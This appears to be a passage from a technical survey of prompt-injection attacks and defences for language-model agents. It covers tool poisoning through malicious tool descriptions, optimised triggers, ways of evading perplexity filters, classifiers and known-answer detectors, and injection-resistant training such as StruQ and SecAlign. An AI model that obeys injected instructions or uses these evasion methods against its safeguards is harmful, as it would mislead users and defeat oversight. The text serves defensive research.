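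An agent that reasons before it acts is harder to attack with a trigger aimed at one exact output. Longer tasks add to the difficulty because the prompt grows with every round. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in tool poisoning, where an attacker manipulates the agent's choice of tools. Many agents connect to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Each tool's provider describes it in ordinary language, and the model reads that description in every round.

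Zhou and colleagues' simplest attack uses no optimised trigger. The attacker disguises a malicious tool as a translator and writes in its description that the agent should call it whenever a certain piece of corrupted text appears. The attacker then plants that text in material that another tool retrieves. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a 20-round task, inserting the corrupted text just before one chosen round. They tried every round from the 2nd to the 20th, 20 times each, for 380 runs per model. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the attack failed from the start. With the 72-billion-parameter version, it sometimes succeeded in early rounds, but the success rate soon dropped almost to zero.

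To describe this, they call an attack ε-persistent if

P( a_t = T_m | C_t ) ≥ ε for every round t in which the condition holds

where a_t is the agent's choice of tool, T_m is the malicious tool and C_t is everything in the prompt at that round. This measures the worst case, not the average. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time in 18 rounds and 10% of the time in one, its average success rate is 86%, but its persistence is only 0.1. The worst case matters to an attacker who can't predict when the agent will come across the planted text.

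Zhou and colleagues suspected that in a long task the agent stops mentioning the corrupted text in its reasoning, and so never acts on it. They tested this by inserting a short phrase about corrupted text at the start of the agent's reasoning. Persistence on the smaller Qwen model rose from 0 to about 0.9.

An attacker can't normally write in the agent's reasoning, so SEAL searches for a trigger that makes the model produce such a phrase itself. It first simulates prompts from different rounds and finds a separate trigger for each. These local triggers tend to depend on details of their prompts. SEAL then merges them into one, replacing tokens step by step and looking for a combination that works across all the prompts. The merged trigger stays fixed for the whole task.

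Zhou and colleagues report that SEAL was effective in seven kinds of multi-round task and that its triggers transferred to other models. In contrast, the triggers of Johnson and colleagues failed to transfer, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that strings largely failed outside the model family used in the search. SEAL's triggers may transfer better because their task is easier. The tool's description already contains the malicious instruction in plain language, which any capable model can read, so the trigger only has to elicit a common phrase. Johnson's triggers had to produce an exact command with nothing else to suggest it.

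### Closed models and newer models

An attacker can also target a model with secret weights without relying on transfer. Labunets and colleagues showed in 2025 that optimised injections can be computed against a commercial model without access to its weights. According to Johnson and colleagues, Fu and colleagues had reported in 2024 that obfuscated prompts, computed with an extension of GCG, made production systems misuse their tools.

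Retrieval models are vulnerable too. Ben-Tov and Sharif used a black-box search method designed for jailbreaks to attack a proprietary OpenAI embedding model. The attack was corpus poisoning, which means planting text that the retrieval software will select. Their search directly improves a passage's chances of selection, whereas Pasquini and colleagues had only tried to keep a trigger from reducing those chances.

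Most of the models in these experiments have between 1 and 13 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024, so they are a better guide to models that run on a phone than to the largest commercial systems of 2026. The studies by Meade, Ball, Ben-Tov, Johnson and their colleagues all used GCG or a variant, so none of them tests Neural Exec. RSAC used Neural Exec in its attack on Apple's on-device model, where the trigger also had to get past filters.

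## 2023 to 2026: detecting triggers with filters and classifiers

Most optimised triggers look like gibberish, so the obvious defence is to reject text that does. A language model can estimate how unlikely any string is, even a new one, whereas a blocklist fails because each search produces a different string. In 2023, researchers used this idea to build filters that caught nearly all of GCG's strings. The filters also flagged many harmless texts, and they have trouble detecting injections written in plain language. Other detectors look for injected instructions instead of odd text.

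### Measuring how odd a text is

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gives the usual formula:

PPL(W) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(w_i | w_1 … w_{i−1}) )

W is a text of n tokens, and P is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, reverses the sign, and uses exp to undo the logarithm. If the model assigns every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if each token were one of 20 equally likely options. A filter rejects a text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

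Suppose ordinary articles have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token trigger has a perplexity of 5,000. Before the final exp, these are averages of 3.00 and 8.52. If an attacker adds the trigger to a 20-token request, the average for the whole prompt is 5.76 and its perplexity is about 316, which is easy to spot. If the attacker hides the same trigger in an article of 1,500 tokens, the average hardly moves:

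(1,500 × 3.00 + 20 × 8.52) / 1,520 = 3.07

The perplexity rises from 20 to about 21.5. Benign articles differ from one another by more than that, so no threshold on the perplexity of the whole text would separate this article from the rest.

*Someone Hid It* (2026), a paper on attacks against retrieval systems, found a similar pattern in real documents. The attack raised the perplexity of every document it altered, but none exceeded the highest perplexity among about 50,000 originals. A filter strict enough to reject the 100 originals with the highest perplexity would still have missed most of the altered documents.

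Scoring short windows avoids this dilution. The filter cuts the text into windows of, say, 10 tokens and flags the whole text if any window is too odd. A 20-token trigger always fills at least one window, which scores about 5,000 in the toy example. Neural Exec triggers are harder to isolate because they have a readable payload in the middle. If 15 trigger tokens come before the payload, the oddest window might contain only 8 of them and 2 ordinary tokens, but it would still score about 1,660.

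The filter is more likely to flag a long benign document by mistake because it checks more windows. An article of 1,500 tokens has 150 windows. If one benign window in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, and the windows are independent, the filter flags 14% of benign articles of this length.

### The first perplexity filters

Alon and Kamfonas tried perplexity filtering on adversarial suffixes in 2023. According to *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks on generative models, they found that a filter based on perplexity alone could flag a large share of harmless prompts. So they trained a classifier to separate adversarial prompts from normal ones and tuned its threshold to balance missed attacks against false alarms.

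Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two perplexity filters in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, using five chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. One filter checked the whole prompt and the other checked 10-token windows. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity they measured on the harmful requests in AdvBench, so all of these requests passed without a suffix. With 20-token GCG suffixes added, at most 1% of the prompts passed.

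When Jain and colleagues ran the filters on ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6% on average and the windowed filter 9%. The rate depended heavily on which model computed the perplexity. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% of instructions with ChatGLM and 16% with Guanaco. AdvBench requests are short English sentences, so a threshold based on them is probably too strict for the variety of things people ask. They considered dropping about one harmless request in ten untenable, and suggested using a high score as a reason to apply further defences, or as one sign among several that a user is malicious.

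They also tested an adaptive attack, by adding perplexity to the loss that GCG minimises:

L = (1 − α) L_target + α L_ppl

The weight α sets how much priority the search gives to passing the filter. At α = 0.1, nearly all suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 17% of the 20-token ones passed the windowed filter, and the attack succeeded 32% of the time. Ten-token suffixes did better, with 32% passing the windowed filter and an attack success rate of 52%. At higher values of α, the attack soon succeeded less often than the harmful request with no suffix. Jain and colleagues concluded that GCG couldn't both pass the filter and jailbreak the model, though they left open whether a better search could.

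*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports a better search, whose jailbreak suffixes have a median perplexity of 23, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times lower than that of GCG suffixes. Perplexity filters therefore catch triggers from one kind of search, but an attacker can switch to another. The paper also tested an output filter that judges how harmful the model's answer is. It blocked 52% to 56% of answers for each of three kinds of suffix, so more natural-looking suffixes had no advantage against it. This kind of filter would still miss a payload that looks harmless, such as a request to add a contact.

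### Harmless text that looks odd

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens, but poorly against one that produced readable text. It also warns that the filter may cause many false alarms, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

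Small mistakes can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexity of "This film is good" as 137. Doubling the last letter raises it to 1,045. Rare surnames and booking references can also raise perplexity, since a model has little basis for predicting their letters. A text message with a name, a flight number and a tracking link may have several windows with higher perplexity than a trigger.

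Perplexity filtering is harder in other languages, especially when the model that computes perplexity was trained mostly on English. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a method for recognising machine-written text, did worse on multilingual texts when it used GPT-2, whose estimates are weaker and less stable outside English. A filter built on GPT-2 could therefore flag a message that switches between two languages, though the paper didn't test injection filters.

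Lowering the threshold to catch readable attacks makes this worse. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) planted false information in a retrieval system's documents, using passages written largely by GPT-4. A threshold low enough to catch most of these passages also flagged a large fraction of the clean ones, because the two groups had similar perplexity.

### Classifiers trained on injections

A trained classifier can learn to recognise injected instructions even when they are fluent. Developers train it on texts labelled as injections or harmless, and it then gives each new text a probability of being an injection. The filter blocks texts above a threshold. *PIArena*, a comparison of defences by Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), explains that Meta's Prompt Guard works this way, using a small language model called DeBERTa. PIGuard is another trained classifier, designed to reduce false alarms. Attention Tracker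 instead checks a language model's attention for unusual patterns while the model reads the text.

A classifier is also a neural network, so an attacker can try to fool it. Jain and colleagues point out that researchers eventually broke the detectors proposed for adversarial images, even when the detectors' weights were secret. They also cite a theoretical result that building a strong detector should be as hard as building a model that resists the attacks.

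In June 2026, Ben-Tov and Sharif reported a universal trigger against the 86-million-parameter version of Llama Prompt Guard 2. They added one fixed string to 1,953 injections that they had not used to find it, and the model classified the vast majority of these texts as harmless. The 2019 triggers similarly made a classifier misclassify film reviews it had never seen, but Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a security filter.

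Ben-Tov and Sharif describe this as a small proof of concept, and they plot the success rate without giving the number. They tested only one classifier and recorded only its verdict. They didn't check whether a language model would still follow an injection with the extra string attached, or whether a perplexity filter would catch the string.

### Testing a model's reaction to the text

Another kind of detector gives the suspect text to a language model and checks whether the text changes the model's behavior. In known-answer detection, the software generates a random key, such as a string of seven letters, and instructs a separate detection model to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows. The model should return the key if the text is harmless, but it may omit the key if the text contains an injected instruction that it follows instead. If the key is missing from the output, the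 software flags the text before the application's main model reads it.

With an ordinary language model, this method produces many false alarms and misses many attacks. DataSentinel (2025) trains the detection model to be easier to hijack, so that it abandons the key more reliably when the text contains an injection. The detection model has no tools and nobody uses its answer, so obeying an injection does no harm. DataSentinel reports near-perfect detection of existing attacks.

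Choudhary and colleagues showed in July 2025 that this design has a basic flaw. The attacker doesn't know the key, but the key is in the same prompt as the attacker's text. The attacker can therefore inject an instruction that makes the detection model return the key and gives the application's main model a different task. The software finds the key in the detection model's reply and passes the text as clean.

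They write the rate of missed attacks as

missed = ε₁ + ε₂

where ε₁ is the probability that the detection model ignores the injection and returns the key as told, and ε₂ is the probability that it obeys the injection. An ordinary injection escapes only through ε₁, because obeying it gives some other output. An injection that asks for the key escapes both ways.

Here is a toy example of how DataSentinel's training affects the two terms. In the remaining cases, the model outputs something else, and the software flags the text.

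| Detection model | Ignores the injection (ε₁) | Obeys it (ε₂) | Ordinary attacks missed | Key-returning attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| After training | 5% | 90% | 5% | 95% |

The training makes the detector better at catching the attacks it was built for but worse at catching one that requests the key. Training it to refuse such requests would conflict with training it to obey injections, and an attacker can phrase the request in endless ways.

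Choudhary and colleagues tested the published DataSentinel detector. They first tried 500 random keys, and the detector output the key in 94% of cases on average. They then injected seven kinds of task, such as spam detection and grammar correction, with 600 texts for each. The detector caught between 1.3% and 12.7% of the texts for six of the tasks. It caught 53.5% for the seventh, summarisation, probably because its developers had used that task in training. The injected tasks also succeeded on the main model up to 88% of the time. DataSentinel's training made the detector model only about 1% better on existing attacks and up to 88% worse on the new one.

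The attack needs only the general wording of the detection instruction, not gradients or gibberish. The test favoured the attacker in one way, because the texts consisted entirely of the attack. An injection in the middle of a long page might control the detection model less reliably.

### Which defences held against GCG

Geng and colleagues published *PIArena* in April 2026 to test defences under the same conditions. They took 1,700 samples from 13 datasets, including questions, summaries and code, and used Qwen3-4B as the application's model. The payloads were instructions to, for example, insert a phishing link, advertise a product or falsely tell users that their subscription had expired. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each attack had succeeded, and its verdicts matched their own in 98 of the 100 cases they checked by hand.

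Besides detectors, researchers tested defences that remove the injection and let the application continue with the rest of the text. DataFilter cleans the text before the main model reads it. PromptArmor uses a language model to find the injected part. PISanitizer deliberately makes a model vulnerable to injections, identifies which words draw the most attention, and deletes them.

They tested GCG only on MultiNews, a set of 100 news summarisation tasks. The table gives attack success rates on that set. "Plain instruction" means the payload without a trigger, and the last column shows results for a readable attack that adapts to the defence.

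| Defence | Plain instruction | GCG | Readable adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 63% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard | 64% | 56% | 99% |
| PIGuard | 54% | 2% | 82% |
| DataSentinel | 20% | 0% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DataFilter | 34% | 4% | 68% |
| PromptArmor | 78% | 60% | 100% |
| PISanitizer | 21% | 11% | 100% |

PIGuard, DataSentinel and DataFilter stopped almost every GCG attack. They stopped far fewer attacks that used the plain instruction alone, so the gibberish seems to have made the injection easier to detect. GCG also succeeded less often than the plain instruction when there was no defence. Attackers had little reason to use it in that case, since the model followed most injected instructions without a trigger. But against SecAlign++, a model trained to resist injections, GCG succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 20% for the plain instruction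 and 44% for the adaptive attack.

Attention Tracker's zeros are less impressive because it flags nearly everything. With no attack present, the undefended application scored 74% on its normal tasks, averaged over all 13 datasets. Attention Tracker reduced that score to 15%, DataSentinel to 55%, DataFilter to 63%, Prompt Guard to 66% and PIGuard to 72%. DataFilter did particularly badly on a task that required finding the right passage in a long text, where the score fell from 100% to 34%. A defence that removes text can therefore cause a kind of false alarm by deleting something the user needed.

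Prompt Guard also missed injections in long texts. On the passage-finding task, plain instructions succeeded 17% of the time with or without it. As with perplexity, a short injection may be too small a part of the text to affect the result.

### Why readable attacks did better

The readable attack in *PIArena* uses a language model to rewrite the payload so that it seems to belong in the document, for example as an author's note. If the defence detects the payload, the attacking model makes the wording less conspicuous. If the payload passes the defence but the main model doesn't follow it, the attacking model makes the instruction more forceful. The attack needs no access to weights and took about eight seconds per sample.

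Readable text has an advantage over GCG's gibberish because it lacks the high perplexity that a filter flags and resembles the benign documents in a classifier's training set. But the readable attack also used the defence's responses, whereas GCG used the gradients of the model it attacked, so the test doesn't show that readability alone made the difference. Ben-Tov and Sharif's string suggests that a gibberish attack might have done better if it had also adapted to the filter.

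Two other automated attacks, PAIR and TAP, also refine readable text by trial and error. On a set of short questions, PAIR got past PIGuard and controlled the model 15% of the time and TAP did so 14% of the time, no better than the plain instruction at 15%. The adaptive attack in *PIArena* succeeded 71% of the time. PAIR and TAP may have done worse because they were originally jailbreak methods and don't start from disguises designed for injected text.

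Some attacks contain no instruction for a filter to detect. Geng and colleagues planted false claims in documents that the model used to answer questions, so a filter would have to distinguish true claims from false ones to block the attack. The attacker got the chosen wrong answer 81% of the time, both without a defence and with PIGuard.

### Static tests and adaptive attackers

Defences often look good in static tests, which use attacks designed before the defence existed or without considering it. On two older static benchmarks, Geng and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0% against both Prompt Guard and PIGuard. On their own 13 datasets, plain instructions succeeded 30% of the time against Prompt Guard and 27% against PIGuard, and the adaptive attack raised these rates to 92% and 79%. For Prompt Guard, about a third of the total increase came from changing the tasks and payloads,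 and the rest from adapting the attack to the defence.

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, examined this problem by using stronger adaptive attacks to bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. The title refers to the attacker's advantage of being able to study the defender's finished design before choosing what to send. Geng and colleagues cite the paper among several that found published defences weaker than first reported, but complain that it doesn't give enough technical detail or code for others to repeat its attacks.

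### How many alerts are real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one text in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 90% of hostile texts and flags 1% of harmless ones. These are the results for a million texts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts, or 0.9%, are real. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless text in 11,000. A filter with a false alarm rate of 9%, like Jain and colleagues' windowed filter, would produce about 900 false alerts for each real one, even if it caught every attack.

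A larger proportion of alerts are real when attacks are more common. If one text in 100 is hostile, nearly half of the first detector's alerts are real. A company whose inbox is attacked every day might therefore find the detector useful, but most phone users would not. Someone whose phone summarises 50 texts a day would get a false alarm every other day, and about 110 false alarms for each real alert.

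## 2024 to 2026: training models to ignore injected instructions

Developers can train a model to treat everything in a data segment as material to work on, even text worded as an instruction. Unlike a filter, which checks text before the model reads it, this adds no delay and raises no alerts, since the model just answers the real task. In tests by their developers, models trained this way ignored nearly all handwritten injections. Optimised strings succeeded more often, but the reported success rates of GCG against a single defence, StruQ, range from 4% to 70%.

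### StruQ: reserved markers and a cleaner

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) is a defence modelled on the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection. The developer supplies the instruction and the data as separate inputs. A front end, ordinary software that runs before the model, joins them into one prompt and marks the start of the instruction, the data and the answer with tokens reserved for that purpose.

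The front end deletes every copy of these markers from the data, so an attacker can't use them to open a new instruction. It repeats this until the text stops changing, because one deletion can create another marker. If the marker were ABC, for example, deleting it from ABABCC would leave ABC.

The model has to learn from examples what the markers mean. Chen and colleagues took a public set of instructions with correct answers, many of which also had some data to work on. They left half of the examples unchanged so that the model would stay useful. In a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they also put a fake answer and imitation markers before the added instruction. Examples without data stayed as they were. The model then learned to give the answer to the original instruction every time, by minimising

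L = −log p(y_w | x)

where x is the whole prompt, including any injected instruction, and y_w is the correct answer.

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, using 208 examples from AlpacaFarm, a collection of tasks for evaluating chat models. A payload at the end of the data told the model to print a particular word. Handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time. The researchers also tried to get past the cleaner with markers that differed slightly from the real ones, for instance by a typo or a missing space. These worked up to 96% of the time on undefended models, but at most 1% with StruQ. GCG still succeeded on 58% of the examples for Llama-7B and 56% for Mistral-7B.

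### SecAlign: an answer to avoid

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), which shares its first author with StruQ, argues that StruQ teaches the model what to answer but not what to avoid. In a ten-class classifier, raising the probability of the right class has to lower the others. A language model has so many possible answers that making one more likely hardly affects any other. The answer to the injected instruction can therefore stay likely enough for an optimised string to make the model produce it.

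SecAlign trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt:

```
Instruction: [task A]
Data: [text for task A] [task B]
Preferred answer: [answer to task A]
Rejected answer: [answer to task B]
```

Task B is the instruction from another example in the same public collection, which already includes an answer to it. Nobody has to write attacks or compare answers by hand. The loss comes from direct preference optimisation, a standard method of preference training:

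L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and π is the probability the model gives to an answer. π_ref is the probability given by a frozen copy of the model from before the training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes.

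Suppose the frozen copy gives both answers a log probability of −50. At the start of training the model is identical to the copy, so both terms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training leaves the preferred answer at −50 and lowers the rejected one to −90, the expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × 40 = 4, and the loss falls to 0.02. If both answers fall to −90, the loss is still 0.69, so lowering both equally doesn't reduce it. On Llama-7B, the average log probability of the rejected answers was about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign.

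With SecAlign, handwritten attacks had a 0% success rate on all five models in the AlpacaFarm test. A reminder in the prompt not to follow commands in the data was much less effective. On Llama-7B, the best handwritten attack succeeded 79% of the time with the reminder and 75% without any defence. SecAlign had little effect on the quality of answers to ordinary instructions, though two models lost 2 to 3 percentage points on the MMLU knowledge test.

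OpenAI's instruction hierarchy applies a similar idea to several levels of authority, with the developer above the user and the user above outside text. Chen and colleagues measured a 1% success rate for one handwritten attack on GPT-4o mini, which reportedly uses the hierarchy. They couldn't run optimised attacks because OpenAI doesn't release the model's weights.

A model can ignore injected instructions without fully learning to treat them as data. Chen and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct sentences that were themselves instructions and asked it to rewrite them more clearly. In the 50 cases they checked by hand, the undefended model treated 16% of the sentences as text to rewrite, while the SecAlign version did so for 52%.

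### What Meta SecAlign changed

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) keeps SecAlign's preference loss but changes the training examples in two ways. One is to put the injected instruction at a random position in the data. SecAlign always puts it at the end, so a model might learn to ignore whatever comes last. SecAlign's results are consistent with this. On the benchmark by Zverev and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SecAlign followed 6.5% of the injections at the end of the data and 11.0% of those at the start, even though injections at the end had worked best without a defence.

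The other change is that the model writes both answers itself before training. It answers task A and task B in separate, clean prompts, and these become the preferred and rejected answers. If the answers came from a public collection, the model would also learn their style and mistakes, which have nothing to do with security. The researchers used the improved method to build a 70-billion-parameter model, and also released an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

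### LocalAlign: injections that resemble the real task

Gong, Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *LocalAlign* that a randomly chosen task B usually has an answer very unlike the right one. If the real task is to answer "True" or "False" to whether a forecast is sunny, and the injected task is a multiplication, the model only has to learn to prefer "True" to "98". A real attacker might want the model to answer "False", or to put a different product at the top of a list of recommendations. With Meta SecAlign, wrong answers closer to the right one tended to be more probable, but the correlation between distance and probability was −0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation.

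LocalAlign starts from a model that already has Meta SecAlign's training. The model writes a new instruction of the same general kind as the real task, for the same data, but with a different answer. Preference training then teaches the model to reject that answer. Pairs that the model finds hard to tell apart count for more, through a separate value of β for each pair:

β_i = β₀ exp(λ tanh z_i)

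β₀ is the usual value, and z_i measures how much smaller the gap between the two answers' log probabilities is than the batch average. With λ = 1, the hardest pairs get up to 2.7 times the usual β and the easiest as little as 0.37 times.

Training on GCG strings would prepare a model for optimised attacks more directly, but it would require computing a string for every example. Gong and colleagues estimate that this would take 31,928 GPU-hours, about 6,400 times the computing time of their standard training, which takes about 2.5 hours on two GPUs.

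### How the defences did

The table gives attack success rates for the main tests. The AlpacaFarm tests all use the payload that asks for one word, and the handwritten rows give the best of several attacks. Adaptive GCG adds ordinary tokens whose embeddings are close to those of the reserved markers, so it can imitate markers that the front end would delete. The attention-based attack comes from *May I have your Attention?*. PISmith is a language model trained to write injections.

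| Defence | Model | Attack | Attacker access | Benchmark | No defence | With defence | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama-7B | Handwritten | Knows the prompt | AlpacaFarm | 96% | 1% | Chen and colleagues, StruQ tests |
| StruQ | Llama-7B | GCG | White-box | AlpacaFarm | 97% | 58% | Chen and colleagues, StruQ tests |
| StruQ | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GCG | White-box | AlpacaFarm | 84% | 4% | Chen and colleagues, SecAlign tests |
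| StruQ | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GCG | White-box | AlpacaFarm | 26.92% | 16.35% | Gong and colleagues |
| SecAlign | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Handwritten | Knows the prompt | AlpacaFarm | 51% | 0% | Chen and colleagues, SecAlign tests |
| SecAlign | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GCG | White-box | AlpacaFarm | 84% | 0% | Chen and colleagues, SecAlign tests |
| SecAlign | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GCG | White-box | AlpacaFarm, 40 examples | not reported | 12.5–45% | *May I have your Attention?* |
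| SecAlign | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Attention-based | White-box | AlpacaFarm, 40 examples | not reported | 20–72.5% | *May I have your Attention?* |
| Meta SecAlign | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Handwritten | Knows the prompt | AlpacaFarm | 89.42% | 1.44% | Gong and colleagues |
| Meta SecAlign | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GCG | White-box | AlpacaFarm | 26.92% | 0% | Gong and colleagues |
| Meta SecAlign | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Adaptive GCG | White-box | AlpacaFarm | 92.31% | 2.40% | Gong and colleagues |
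| LocalAlign | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Adaptive GCG | White-box | AlpacaFarm | 92.31% | 0.48% | Gong and colleagues |
| Meta SecAlign | not specified | PISmith | Outputs only | HotpotQA and Qasper | 97% | 65% | Gong and colleagues |
| LocalAlign | not specified | PISmith | Outputs only | HotpotQA and Qasper | 97% | 25.5% | Gong and colleagues |

### Why the figures for StruQ disagree

The reported GCG success rates against StruQ, about 60% and 16.35%, come from tests with the same payload and benchmark but different models. The rate was 58% on Llama-7B, a base model that first learned to follow instructions during StruQ's training. It was 16.35% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The SecAlign tests applied StruQ to both kinds of model, and GCG succeeded 41% to 60% of the time on three base models, compared with 15% and 4% on two that could already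 follow instructions.

GCG was also much weaker in the test by Gong and colleagues. Without a defence, it succeeded on only 27% of the examples, while handwritten attacks reached 89%. GCG had reached 97% on undefended Llama-7B. In both tests, StruQ cut GCG's success rate by about 40% of its undefended level. The similar reductions may be a coincidence, since the reduction on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 95%, but they mean that GCG's 16.35% success rate against StruQ is not evidence that StruQ works better than first reported.

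Adaptive GCG was designed to be a stronger attack than plain GCG, but it succeeded less often against StruQ (11.54% of the time). This also suggests that the searches were far from finding the best strings.

### An attack that uses the model's attention

In July 2025, *May I have your Attention?* described a stronger search than GCG, which optimizes only the likelihood of the target output. The new attack first searches for tokens that make the model pay more attention to the payload, which it must follow for the attack to work, and less to the rest of the prompt. This search gives more weight to the parts of the attention mechanism that most affect the target output. Ordinary GCG then continues from the resulting string. The jailbreak suffixes studied by Ben-Tov and colleagues instead drew the model's attention to themselves.

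The attacker needs white-box access and must know the whole prompt, including the user's request. Few real attackers know this much, but the StruQ and SecAlign tests with GCG made similar assumptions. The attack computes a separate string for each example and tries to produce the same fixed output each time. The researchers chose 50 of the 208 AlpacaFarm examples and reported results for 40, because their hardware couldn't handle the other ten.

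The attack succeeded 20% of the time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 75% on Mistral-7B-Instruct when it used the same number of extra tokens as the original SecAlign tests, all placed after the payload. Adding five tokens before the payload raised the rate on the Llama model to 57.5%, though with only 40 examples, the true value of that rate could be from about 42% to 71%. Adding another ten tokens before the payload raised the rate to 72.5% on the Llama model and 82.5% on the Mistral model.

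Position may matter as much as the number of tokens. On the Llama model, the first five tokens before the payload added 37.5 percentage points, and the next five added only 2.5. Neural Exec also puts tokens on both sides of the payload, while the GCG tests of StruQ and SecAlign put them only after it. The researchers didn't try putting the extra tokens after the payload, so the effect of position remains uncertain.

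The results for plain GCG also cast doubt on the earlier tests. With the original number of tokens, GCG succeeded on 12.5% of the examples for SecAlign's Llama model and 32.5% for its Mistral model, where Chen and colleagues had reported 0% and 1%. The gap is too large to be due to chance in choosing 40 examples. The starting string may explain it, since in the 2025 experiments the outcome of a single search depended heavily on that string. A low GCG success rate can therefore mean that the search missed an effective string that does exist.

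GCG alone succeeded against StruQ on 28 of 40 examples for a Mistral model and 23 of 40 for a Llama 3 model. The attention-based attack then succeeded on 10 of the 12 remaining Mistral examples and 8 of the 17 remaining Llama examples, bringing the combined success rates to 95% and 78%.

### Adaptive attacks and unfamiliar tasks

Gong and colleagues found that plain GCG never succeeded against Meta SecAlign, but adaptive GCG succeeded on five of 208 examples (2.40%). Plain GCG's score of zero therefore didn't mean that all other optimised strings would fail. Adaptive GCG succeeded on one example against LocalAlign, but the difference between five and one could easily be due to chance.

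Meta SecAlign was more vulnerable when the task changed. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from several passages, and Qasper asks about research papers. On Llama 3.1, handwritten attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign on 44% of the HotpotQA examples and 45% of the Qasper ones, compared with 8% and 7% against LocalAlign. When Gong and colleagues trained LocalAlign without the new instructions that resemble the real task, its rates rose to 24% and 27%, so those instructions account for much of the improvement.

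The defenses that improved resistance also made the model follow instructions less exactly. On IFEval, which tests this skill, undefended Llama 3.1 scored 80.3%, Meta SecAlign 75.2% and LocalAlign 73.9%. Gong and colleagues describe LocalAlign's usefulness as comparable to the undefended model's, but a loss of 6 percentage points could matter for an assistant that has to follow detailed requests.

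They also tested the defences with PISmith, which Yin and colleagues published in 2026. PISmith uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker writes injections, and the defended model's responses are used to train it to write more of the kinds that succeed. PISmith doesn't need access to the defended model's weights. Averaged over HotpotQA and Qasper, its injections succeeded 65% of the time against Meta SecAlign and 25.5% against LocalAlign.

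PISmith's results show that keeping the weights secret doesn't protect these defences if the attacker can query the model often enough to train on its responses. But Gong and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each defended model. PISmith gives an attacker a reusable program for writing injections, not a universal trigger.

GCG succeeded against SecAlign++ in Geng and colleagues' tests on news summaries, which is another reason not to generalise from AlpacaFarm. AlpacaFarm's texts are short, and a model that has learned to ignore a request for one word may still follow a more natural instruction in a long article.

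### One test with Neural Exec

Most of these attacks optimise a string for one example and one fixed output, so they don't directly measure resistance to universal triggers. The SecAlign tests are an exception because they included Neural Exec. Chen and colleagues computed a universal prefix and suffix, and placed between them the usual one-word payload and a sentence telling the model to ignore earlier instructions. They say they ran all optimised attacks against the SecAlign model after its defensive training.

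| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 63% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Llama-7B | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 32% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for SecAlign are weaker evidence than they look, because Neural Exec did badly in this test even against undefended models. The best handwritten attack beat it on four of the five, whereas Pasquini and colleagues had found that Neural Exec beat handwritten attacks.

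The payload may explain part of the difference. Pasquini and colleagues left out payloads with very short answers when they searched for triggers, while Chen and colleagues used a payload whose whole answer was one word. Chen and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the output began with that word. If a model did its original task first and then obeyed the payload, the attack would count as a failure under that rule but as a partial execution, and so a success, in the 2024 Neural Exec tests.

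Testing a single payload can't show whether a trigger is universal either. A better test would compute a trigger on the defended model, try it with many kinds of payload not used in the search, and count partial executions separately. It would also need to show that the same search works on the undefended model.

The results of the other attacks don't settle whether a universal trigger exists for SecAlign. The attention-based attack fits each string to one prompt, so its success doesn't prove that such a trigger exists. StruQ's developers attribute the success of optimised attacks partly to their fit with the task, which would put a universal trigger at a disadvantage. But GCG's low success rates against SecAlign rose when other researchers repeated the search, and Neural Exec's might rise too.

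### What this means for smaller models

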